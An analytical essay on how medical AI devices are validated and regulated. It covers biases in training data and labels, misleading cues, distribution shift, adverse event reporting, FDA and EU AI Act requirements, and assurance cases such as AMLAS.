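Leaving a group such as children out of the training examples has much the same effect as leaving a requirement out of ordinary software. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 public collections of medical images. In the 116 with enough information about age, children made up just under 1% of patients, compared with 22% of the US population. Manufacturers may have better private data, but researchers often develop their methods on the public collections.

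AI models trained on adults can be much less accurate on children's scans. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies that tested such models on children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. Programs that look for lung nodules, which are small growths, found 68–100% of them in adults but only 26–68% in children. These ranges cover different programs and patients, so they don't give a precise size for the drop.

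If a firm sells such a program for adults only, and a hospital uses it on a child, the firm has broken no promise. Selling it for children too is more worrying. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI-enabled devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Firms had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone. There was no information for the other 99.

Design validation could catch this fault if the design input specifies the groups the device is for and the validation plan sets a minimum number of patients from each. If the plan requires only a representative sample, the firm may draw it from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and it may include no children under five. An inspector would then find a planned test, a passing result and all the required signatures.

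### Wrong labels

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The model learns from the labels, and the firm usually also scores the model against them.

*A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (2026) describes a model that checks photographs of blood for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. According to the original labels, the model gave 11 false alarms and missed the parasite in 33 images. Three epidemiologists re-examined those 44 images and 40 others without knowing the earlier answers. Their majority vote matched the model's result on six of the 11 false alarms and three of the 33 misses. More than half of the apparent false alarms were therefore probably labeling errors.

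The experts also looked at 20 images that the model and the labels had both classed as free of parasites, and they disagreed with that classification for five of them. The experts may have been wrong, since they were unanimous on only 82% of the images overall. But if they were right, the model and the labels were both wrong about those five images, and the original test counted five missed infections as correct answers. A firm that saves money by re-examining only the cases where its model and labels differ would never find mistakes like these.

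Models can tolerate some scattered labelling errors. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the tissue slides used for training. Performance held up until about 10% of the labels were wrong in one yes-or-no task, and about 20% in lung and colon cancer tasks. Consistent errors are probably more harmful. If a labeller always overlooks small tumours on the scans, the model will learn to overlook them too.

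A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an algorithm that used spending on patients as a stand-in for how much care they needed, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Even perfectly accurate spending figures would not have solved this problem. A design review might have solved it if a reviewer had asked whether spending measures need.

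To catch ordinary mislabelling, the firm has to define what counts as the true answer, such as a biopsy result or the majority view of three doctors, and have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the first answers. A form confirming that a qualified reader labelled every image doesn't show that the firm did either. Even an empty label file can go unnoticed. *Reliability of a convolutional neural network in segmenting multiple sclerosis lesions* (2026) describes a test patient whose lesion file was found to be empty only afterwards. The results improved substantially once that patient was removed.

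### Misleading cues

A model may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) cites a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' traits and details of how the hospital had handled them, almost regardless of the X-ray. In another case, surgical ink on the skin influenced a system for recognising melanoma. These examples are several years old. They show that the fault occurs but not how common it is in devices on sale.

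Such a model could pass validation. Doctors often mark the moles that worry them, so suppose that 85% of the melanomas in a firm's images have ink nearby, compared with 10% of the harmless moles. A model that flagged only the moles with ink nearby would have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% on those images. It would miss every melanoma in a clinic that photographs moles before marking them.

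Testing more patients from the same clinics would not help, because their images would have ink too. The firm's risk analysis has to list cues that might reveal the diagnosis, and its testers have to change each cue while keeping everything else the same, for example by photographing the same moles before and after marking. Tests at hospitals with different habits may reveal cues that nobody thought of. But the list will never be complete. A finished risk file might mention ink and rulers but not the portable X-ray machine that a hospital uses only for its sickest patients, and an inspector could not easily tell that anything was missing.

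### Poor performance in a subgroup

Even with representative training data, a model may do badly in a small group of patients. If it finds only 60% of cancers in a group that accounts for one cancer in ten, and 93% of all other cancers, its overall sensitivity is still about 90%.

Hua and colleagues trained models on four sets of mostly adult chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then tested them on healthy children aged ten or under. The younger the child, the more often the models falsely detected an enlarged heart, whichever data set they were trained on. The correlation between age and the false positive rate, adjusted for differences between the models, was −0.93. A single average for all the children would have hidden this trend. The researchers suspected that image contrast might be a misleading cue, but the false positive rate stayed high when they corrected for it. The children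 all came from one data set and all were healthy, so the study can't show how often the models would miss real disease.

A validation plan can expose a subgroup on which the model performs poorly if it names the subgroup, gives it a separate pass mark and includes enough of its patients. The last condition is easy to neglect. In the example above, a test with 100 cancers would have only ten from that subgroup. About one time in six, the model would find at least eight of those ten by chance. The firm could then truthfully report that it had done a subgroup analysis and found little cause for concern.

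Most public summaries don't break results down by sex, age, race or a similar factor. Lin and colleagues found such breakdowns for 60 of the 691 devices (8.7%).

### Distribution shift

A model can also pass a good test and then get worse without anyone changing it. Babic and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the patients or images change, as when a hospital starts treating older people. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis changes, as when a new virus produces symptoms that used to suggest a bacterial infection. After American hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, alerts from one widely used sepsis model more than doubled within weeks.

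Sebin and Sebin cite a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time it produced more false positives, and a smaller share of its alerts proved correct. That share can fall even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because it also depends on how common the disease is. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 47% of alerts are correct when one patient in ten has the disease, but only 30% when one in 20 has it. Doctors would find the alerts much less useful, yet the device would still meet its specification.

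No test before release can rule out distribution shift, because the new data don't exist yet. A firm can prepare for it in its risk analysis by stating the conditions in which the test results should hold, what it will measure after release, and what result will make it act. A plan to review complaints every three months would look complete, but it would probably miss a drop of a few percentage points in a model's sensitivity, because doctors are unlikely to notice the drop and complain.

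### What adverse event reports contain

Adverse event reports could catch some problems that recalls miss, because the reporting rule is broader. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires a manufacturer to report an event if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, including through inadequate design or user error. A missed cancer could therefore be reportable even if the detector met its specification, so Babic and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they describe problems without malfunctions as untracked. If nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, however, the manufacturer has to report only malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries.

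Few reports about machine-learning devices concern an algorithm's results. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis of 266 such reports, in which a wrong result was the main problem in only 25 (9%). One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly because of mechanical and other hardware failures. Of all 266 reports, 16% described actual harm.

Five of the 266 reports involved people whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error, because the monitor is for detecting irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks. The monitor apparently worked as specified, but at least one person delayed seeking help because of its reading.

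Babic and colleagues assembled a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 (63%). The researchers state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their own table add up to only 82%. The set contains 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Neither death appeared to be related to the device, according to the reports. One of the injuries followed a false-negative heart analysis, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst's mistake.

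Many of the reports lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the counts Babic and colleagues give come to 65%. The missing locations matter most for the faults discussed here. If a model fails only with one hospital's scanners, ten reports from that hospital would be a strong clue, but nobody can see the pattern without knowing where the events took place.

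A report with empty fields may still have a useful written description, so these percentages don't show how many reports contain too little information to classify. Ren and colleagues provide a rough indication. They found adverse event reports or European safety notices for 77 AI-enabled devices, and 18 of those devices (23%) had at least one report or notice coded "insufficient information". Firms had recalled nine of the 18, so vague reports are not necessarily about trivial problems. But a device with many reports is more likely both to have at least one vague report and to have been recalled.

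### How many patients does it take to notice a drop?

A hospital could look for lost accuracy itself instead of waiting for reports. Suppose it wants to know whether a cancer detector's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, which would double the number of missed cancers. It will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cancers it needs is:

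n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each sensitivity.

With 69 cancers, the hospital would raise the alarm if the detector missed 12 or more. At 90% sensitivity, the detector would miss about seven on average, and would miss 12 or more by chance about 4% of the time. At 80% sensitivity, it would miss about 14 on average, and 12 or more about 75% of the time. The formula therefore slightly overstates the chance of noticing the lower sensitivity.

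If 0.5% of the people who come for screening have cancer, the hospital must screen about 13,800 to find 69 cancers. At 5,000 a year, that would take almost three years. Detecting the drop in the FDA's example of a recall, from 95% to 90%, would take about 150 confirmed cases, or 30,000 patients at the same prevalence. A manufacturer that pooled data from 20 such hospitals would need only months, but the average could then hide a drop at just one of them.

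The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows every patient's true diagnosis. Patients with a positive result usually have further tests, while those with a negative result usually go home. Suppose the detector's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and the hospital learns of only half the cancers the detector misses. Out of 100 cancers, the hospital would count 80 found and ten missed, and calculate a sensitivity of 89%. It would conclude that almost nothing had changed, however many patients it screened.

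Counting how many patients the detector flags would be much quicker because it requires no diagnoses, and it could reveal a large change such as the jump in sepsis alerts. But it would miss this drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, which at 0.5% prevalence removes one flag for every 2,000 patients, too small a change to notice among the false alarms.

### Does the gap lie in the process or in what firms specify?

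Supporters of process-based assurance could fairly object that a process can deal with most of these faults. Sebin and Sebin propose checking labels, missing data and the representation of subgroups before release, then regularly checking accuracy and subgroup errors. They want hospitals and developers to set limits in advance and decide who will act if the model crosses one, for example by restoring an earlier version. A regulator could require all of this, and an inspector could check it. On this view, a firm that validates its model on the wrong patients has a poor specification, just like a pump manufacturer that never asked nurses how they enter a dose.

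A better specification would also help with recalls. If a firm specifies a sensitivity of at least 85% in children and the device achieves 60%, the device is in violation, and correcting it would generally be a recall.

There is some evidence that firms respond when a regulator asks for more. In 2021 the FDA made recommendations on transparency and on monitoring for bias. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of devices cleared before that year and 19.3% of those cleared from then on, though growing public concern about bias may also have contributed to the increase. About four in five of the newer devices still had no such results. Over the same period, the share of summaries reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, so firms did not become more open about everything.

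The objection seems right about unrepresentative data, most wrong labels and any subgroup that someone has thought to name. It is weaker for misleading cues that nobody has thought of. It is also weaker for distribution shift, because a rule can require monitoring but can't supply the confirmed cases that monitoring needs. Monitoring each subgroup separately takes many more of those cases. Two sexes, four age bands and five makes of scanner make 40 groups, and noticing a drop from 90% to 80% in each would take 2,760 confirmed cancers. At a 5% risk of a false alarm per group, the hospital should also expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. It would therefore have to concentrate on the few groups where it had a medical or technical reason to expect trouble.

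No one has shown that such checks protect patients, either. Sebin and Sebin find only limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm, and say their own proposed safeguards still need testing.

Firms also have a reason not to write the stricter specification voluntarily. Each claim about a subgroup is another that the device can fail to meet, so a firm that claims only an average sensitivity runs less risk of a recall than one that makes a separate claim for children.

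## How much do current rules for medical AI rely on process?

Current rules for medical AI rely mostly on process. Manufacturers must have procedures for managing risks, data and updates. They must often test the finished model and report the results too, but few rules set a required level of performance. Many of the requirements aimed at machine learning are not yet binding. The FDA had not finalised its main guidance on the subject in October 2026, and the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

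### What the FDA requires and recommends

American manufacturers of AI-enabled devices must follow the 2026 quality rule, which has no provisions specific to models or training data. The FDA covers those in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which describes what firms should submit before sale and how they should manage a model throughout its life. According to *AI as health care*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, under the guidance developers should describe the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias early, and monitor it after release for problems such as drift.

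The FDA labels the draft "Not for implementation", and even the final version will contain only recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026 and is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends next September. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations complained that the draft partly repeats existing guidance. The recommendations probably have some influence already, since a firm that wants quick clearance has good reason to supply what reviewers are likely to ask for.

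The FDA can also set binding requirements, called special controls, for a particular type of Class II device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new orders that do this. One covers software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that destroys tissue. The other covers software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera, and its controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

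Some special controls are demanding. The federal rule for medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on scans, requires the firm to show that doctors read scans better with the program than without it. The test set must also contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate the program's performance in each.

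The rule for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which can send readings to devices such as insulin pumps, goes further and sets numerical accuracy requirements. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for example, the firm must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a reference blood measurement. A monitor that falls short does not comply, however good the firm's records are.

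The agency has been slower to set requirements for performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI-enabled devices after release and what should trigger a closer look at one, but the request created no new duties. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on assessing the risks of devices that use generative AI (which produces text, images or other content), evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the paper is not even a draft guidance.

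The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating generative AI devices before sale, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Judging by the name, this would probably mean more direct tests of what a device can do, which could change how much the agency relies on process.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This makes sense only if the monitoring works, but a single hospital might need years to notice a large drop in a cancer detector's sensitivity.

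In January 2026 the FDA also narrowed what it regulates in practice by revising its guidance on clinical decision support and wellness products. It generally does not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasons for the recommendation. It took a similar approach to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure for general wellness. Programs that analyse medical images are still devices, so the change does not affect most of the FDA's AI list. Faults in the products it does affect are less likely to appear in the recall database.

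### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess that device. This includes the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's analysis. Four articles of the Act, in its 2024 text, contain the duties closest to the faults discussed so far:

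- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The firm must test the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which it chooses itself.
- Article 10 covers data, including how the firm collects and labels them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The firm must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.
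- Article 17 requires a written quality management system with 13 listed elements, from design control to record-keeping.

A firm can comply with Article 9's testing duty by choosing an easy threshold. Suppose one firm requires its cancer detector to have a sensitivity of 95%, and the detector achieves 93%. A competitor requires 80% and achieves 82%. The competitor's detector passes and the first firm's fails, even though the competitor's misses more than twice as many cancers (18 in 100, compared with seven). An assessor could object that 82% is not an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify a minimum figure.

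Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the assessor could point to the better detector, because the regulation requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, judged against the current state of the art. Manufacturers will have to satisfy both this regulation and the AI Act. Taylor Wessing advises them to build the AI Act's duties into their existing ISO 13485 quality system instead of creating a second one. That should be fairly easy for Article 17, which requires much the same kinds of procedure.

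### Will the AI Act still apply to devices in 2028?

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

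The harder dispute was over which law should govern medical AI. Annex I of the Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A laws must meet the high-risk duties directly. Products covered by Section B laws are exempt from most of the Act, and their own laws are supposed to deal with AI. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B.

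MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case for the move. It argues that a firm developing AI to detect cancer in pathology samples must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety under device law, so a separate procedure for the AI would duplicate the work. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it, and that copying the Act's requirements into device law would not make up for the loss.

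MedTech Europe's argument is fairly strong for accuracy, because device law already requires clinical evidence. It is weaker for data, because the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 10 on data governance, and a clinical study can contain the same labelling errors as the training set.

The final Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. It also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a product's own law has similar ones for AI, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Until the Commission uses that power, manufacturers must prepare for both sets of rules.

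A second bill could still reverse the outcome. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider reform of device law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move devices to Section B, which would exempt them from most of the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

Parliament's health committee approved the reform on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, but the concern may still be right. As of December 2026, the reform is not yet law, so manufacturers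 can't be sure whether Articles 9, 10, 15 and 17 will ever apply to them directly.

### Sorting the requirements

Voluntary principles and standards also shape what firms do. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. The principles include using representative data, keeping training and test data separate, and monitoring models after release. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets out a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate does not establish how accurate any particular model is.

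The table sorts the main requirements by what a firm must do to comply: have a procedure, produce and report a result, or meet a stated threshold. The third column shows who decides what is good enough.

| Requirement | Group | Who sets the standard | Binding in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US quality system rule | Procedure | Mostly the firm | Yes |
| US rule for image analysers: doctors must do better with the program | Threshold | The rule, but it does not say how much better | Yes, for this type |
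| Same rule: performance in important subgroups | Result | FDA reviewers | Yes, for this type |
| US rule for integrated glucose monitors | Threshold | The rule, in numbers | Yes, for this type |
| FDA draft guidance: performance in representative populations | Result | FDA reviewers | No |
| FDA draft guidance: monitoring after release | Procedure | Mostly the firm | No |
| Predetermined change control plan | Procedure | The firm, with the FDA's agreement | Only for firms that have one |
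| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | Procedure | Mostly the firm | No, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 10: data | Procedure | The firm and its assessor | No, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15: accuracy | Result | The firm and its assessor | No, from August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 17: quality management | Procedure | Mostly the firm | No, from August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation: clinical evaluation | Result | The firm and its assessor | Yes |
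| Good machine learning practice | Procedure | The firm | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedure | The firm | Voluntary |

Of the 14 entries, eight are procedures, four are results and two are thresholds. Only the glucose monitor rule gives a number, and it applies whether or not the monitor uses machine learning.

The totals depend on how one divides the rules. Counting each element of Article 17 separately would raise the number of procedures to 20 out of 26. Some entries could also go in another group. Article 10, for example, sets a condition for the data as well as for how the firm handles them, though nobody has defined "sufficiently representative" in numbers.

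The balance changes if we count only the requirements that already bind firms: one concerns procedure, two concern results and two set thresholds. But the procedural requirement is the whole American quality system, which covers nearly every device, while each threshold covers a single type. A firm with a new program for predicting sepsis would have to follow the quality rule in full but would not have to meet either threshold.

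### Do the requirements address the faults?

A requirement addresses a fault directly if it names the fault or calls for a check aimed at it. By this definition, current and planned rules directly address most of the faults that have led to recalls, and most of the machine-learning faults that may not show up in recalls.

| Fault | Most relevant requirement | Addressed directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
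| Logic or calculation error | Verification under the quality rule | Yes |
| Fault introduced by a change | Change control under the quality rule | Yes |
| Missing or wrong requirement | Input review and risk management | Partly; the firm must resolve gaps it finds |
| Misleading screen or data entry | Validation against users' needs; EU duty to reduce use errors | Yes |
| Unexpected interaction between products | EU duty to make devices work safely with products they are meant to operate with | Yes, for intended combinations |
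| Unrepresentative training data | Article 10; FDA draft guidance | Yes, but not yet binding |
| Wrong labels | Article 10 | Yes, but not yet binding |
| Misleading cues | Article 10's checks for bias; Article 15 on robustness | Only indirectly |
| Poor performance in a subgroup | US rule for image analysers; FDA draft guidance | Yes, but binding only for some devices |
| Distribution shift | Monitoring after sale; FDA draft guidance | Yes, but mostly through procedures |

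US rules have directly covered the first two faults since 1997, yet firms have kept recalling products for software design and software changes. A direct requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will find a fault, even when the methods for finding it are well known.

The clearest gap concerns misleading cues. A firm could examine its data for bias between men and women, as Article 10 would require, without checking for cues such as ink marks that doctors had drawn beside melanomas.

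### Why do regulators prefer procedures?

Current rules rely on process partly because devices vary too much for the same thresholds to suit them all. According to the FDA's 1997 design guidance, the regulation sets a framework instead of prescribing particular practices because design controls apply to a wide variety of devices. AI adds to this variety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) notes that generative devices alone range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

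Whether a given sensitivity is acceptable depends on the device's job. A sensitivity of 90% may be enough for a program that only moves urgent scans to the front of a queue, because doctors will still read the scans it misses. But missing one cancer in ten could be disastrous if the program decides by itself who goes home. The FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

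This is a good argument against one threshold for all medical AI, but a weaker argument against a threshold for each type of device. The FDA already sorts devices into about 1,700 types, and the glucose monitor rule shows that it can set numerical thresholds for one of them.

Glucose is an easy case because a blood test gives a reliable answer within minutes. Checking a cancer detector's result may require a biopsy or years of follow-up, and the detector's score depends heavily on which patients it is tested on. A detector that finds 90% of small, faint tumours may be better than one that finds 95% of large, obvious ones. A minimum sensitivity would mean little unless the regulator also specified the test cases.

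The other main objection is that fixed tests date quickly, while rules take a long time to write. The FDA first applied its classification of capsule camera software in December 2023 and published the order almost three years later. If it finalises its AI guidance at the end of fiscal 2027, it will have done so 32 months after the draft. A test set that old would contain no scans from newer machines, and if it were public, firms could tune their models to it. A requirement to "validate on representative patients" would still make sense after the scanners had changed.

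But the minimum score may stay valid after the test cases go out of date. If doctors agree that a certain kind of detector should find at least 85% of cancers, that judgement could hold for years while the regulator replaces the scans. One risk of setting a minimum is that some firms may stop improving once they reach it.

Neither reason prevents a regulator from making firms publish the thresholds they choose. Article 15 would partly do this by requiring firms to declare their product's accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that most public summaries in the United States give no sensitivity figure, so a hospital there often can't tell whether the detector it is buying passed a test at 95% sensitivity or at 80%.

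## What can direct evidence about the product add?

Direct evidence about a finished product can reveal faults that a firm's records don't show, such as a cancer detector's poor performance on one make of scanner. It can't replace good records, because a test result means little if nobody knows which version the firm tested or how many versions it tried. An assurance case can combine both kinds of evidence, but nobody has shown that assurance cases reduce faults, and some have become a paperwork exercise.

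### The argument for judging the product

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why checks on process work better in factories than in software firms. A factory makes thousands of identical bolts, so a sample shows how good the process is, and the process determines the quality of the rest. Software firms rarely make the same thing twice. The report concludes that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable.

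The committee recommended "the three Es": explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim should state a property, the conditions in which it holds and, ideally, how often it may fail. For example, a railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" signal once in 10,000 hours but a wrong "go" signal only once in 100 million hours, because a wrong "stop" causes a delay and a wrong "go" may kill people. Developers must support each claim with evidence, usually from both testing and analysis. They may choose their own methods, so they need the expertise to choose well.

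Claims about software should cover its effects in the world as well as what the program does. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds. Its software allowed reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The aircraft slid on water for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot. The software met its specification. If the developers had needed to defend the claim that reverse thrust is disabled only in the air, they might have noticed that an aircraft can be on the ground without compressing both sets of gear.

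The committee's recommendation rests more on reasoning than on data. In the summary published by the National Academies, the committee admits there is little evidence about how well any development method or certification scheme works. It also describes the safety record of aircraft software as excellent, although the industry follows DO-178B, a standard that prescribes much of the development process. The committee suggests the standard may help mainly by encouraging a careful culture. If so, requiring a process can make products safer even when proof of compliance is weak evidence that a particular product is safe.

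Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, make a similar argument by comparing a pacemaker with a baby walker. Regulators publish specific tests for baby walkers, including one that measures the force needed to tip a walker over when it hits an obstacle, but they judge a pacemaker's software mainly by general standards for how firms should develop software. The paper compares this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. A good process supports a prediction about a firm's products on average, which may not hold for the particular pacemaker a patient has.

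However, product tests have to measure the relevant hazard. The tipping tests could not show whether a baby in a walker would fall down the stairs, so later standards added tests with moving walkers. Canada eventually banned walkers because even one that passes every test may still be dangerous.

Direct evidence can also take a lot of work to produce. In 1988 Canadian regulators had to decide whether to license the Darlington nuclear power station, which had the country's first software-controlled shutdown system. They required mathematical proofs that the software was correct, and the proofs for the two shutdown systems filled more than 20 large binders. The regulators granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign of the software to make it easier to maintain. For the redesign, the operator agreed with the regulators in advance on what evidence to deliver and used software tools for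 much of the proof work, and licensing went far more smoothly.

This approach suits a shutdown system because engineers can specify exactly when the reactor must stop. Nobody can define a tumour on a scan as exactly, so the developers of a model that detects tumours can't offer the same kind of proof and have to rely mostly on tests.

### Why test results need good records

Supporters of process-based assurance can reply that product evidence can't be trusted without a sound process. Suppose a firm develops 20 versions of a cancer detector, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, and tests them all on the same 100 cancers. If the versions make independent errors, there is an 88% chance that at least one will score 90% or more. The firm could submit that version with a genuine test report, and a reviewer who saw only the report would be misled. Real versions would share many of their errors,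 which would reduce the effect, but the reviewer would still need an honest record of every version the firm tested in order to detect it.

Careless data handling can do similar harm. If 200 of the 1,000 cancers in a test set come from patients whose other scans were in the training set, the model might find 99% of those 200 and 85% of the rest. Its measured sensitivity would be 88%, three points too high. Even a perfect test is little evidence of patients' safety if the firm then ships a different version.

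The National Research Council accepts this point and expects developers to use process evidence to show, for example, that the software in the field is the software they tested. Maibaum writes that the product itself is "clearly not enough" without documents such as specifications and test records. Participants at an earlier National Academies workshop reached some consensus that certification needs both product and process evidence, with process evidence secondary.

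Supporters of process evidence and supporters of product evidence therefore disagree less than they appear to. Version control and complete test logs are valuable because they make product evidence believable. Design review minutes are much weaker evidence, since they show that people discussed the design but not that they found its faults.

### A small assurance case

Engineers often call an assurance case a safety case. The invented example below is for a program that marks possible lung tumours on CT scans.

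The main claim is that the program is acceptably safe for helping radiologists find lung tumours. The context limits that claim to adults, to three makes of scanner, and to hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan. It also defines "acceptably safe" as meaning that radiologists find at least as many tumours with the program as without it and order no more than 5% extra biopsies. The firm then divides the main claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence.

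| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program finds at least 85% of tumours | It found 270 of 300 (90%) at hospitals that supplied no training data | The true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%, and other hospitals may differ |
| It does so on each make of scanner | It found 92, 91 and 87 out of 100 tumours on makes A, B and C | On make C, the true figure could be as low as 79% |
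| It does not rely on misleading cues | Hiding tubes and text on the scans hardly changed its answers | There may be cues that nobody thought to hide |
| Radiologists use its marks sensibly | In a trial, 12 radiologists found more tumours with the program and ordered no extra biopsies | They may become less careful after months of use |
| Hospitals receive the version that the firm tested | The released files match those in the test report | A hospital may change the settings |
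| The firm will notice if performance drops | It plans to compare the program's marks with later diagnoses | A small drop could take years to detect |

The second row is the weakest. The firm could test more scans from make C or remove that scanner from the context. Either change would be an improvement. A form that only required the firm to state whether it had done a subgroup analysis would not have prompted either one.

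Small doubts also add up. If a main claim depends on six independent sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 74% sure of the main claim. If the sub-claims are related, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest judging a case by its logic, its probabilities, the challenges people have raised and the risks that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) calculate probabilities only for cases that are already logically sound, since a precise number would not fix a bad argument.

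AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building cases like this one. It has six stages: defining the model's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

For the lung program, the developers would start with a hazard, such as a radiologist overlooking a tumour because the program did not mark it. They would turn this into a requirement for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity on each make of scanner. That requirement would determine which scans they had to collect for training and testing. They would verify the model on scans not used in training, then check it again as part of the hospital's whole system before deployment.

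The chain from hazard to data is the part of AMLAS most useful for finding faults that recalls tend to miss. Someone who has to explain why the training scans are suitable for make C is more likely to notice that only a few of them came from make C. But AMLAS is itself a process, and a firm could complete all six stages with too low a requirement or the wrong patients in its test set.

### Did assurance cases make infusion pumps safer?

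There is no good evidence that assurance cases made infusion pumps safer. In 2010, the FDA asked for an assurance case for each pump. After a trial period, which FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) calls beta testing, it issued final guidance in December 2014. The guidance makes recommendations that are not legally binding.

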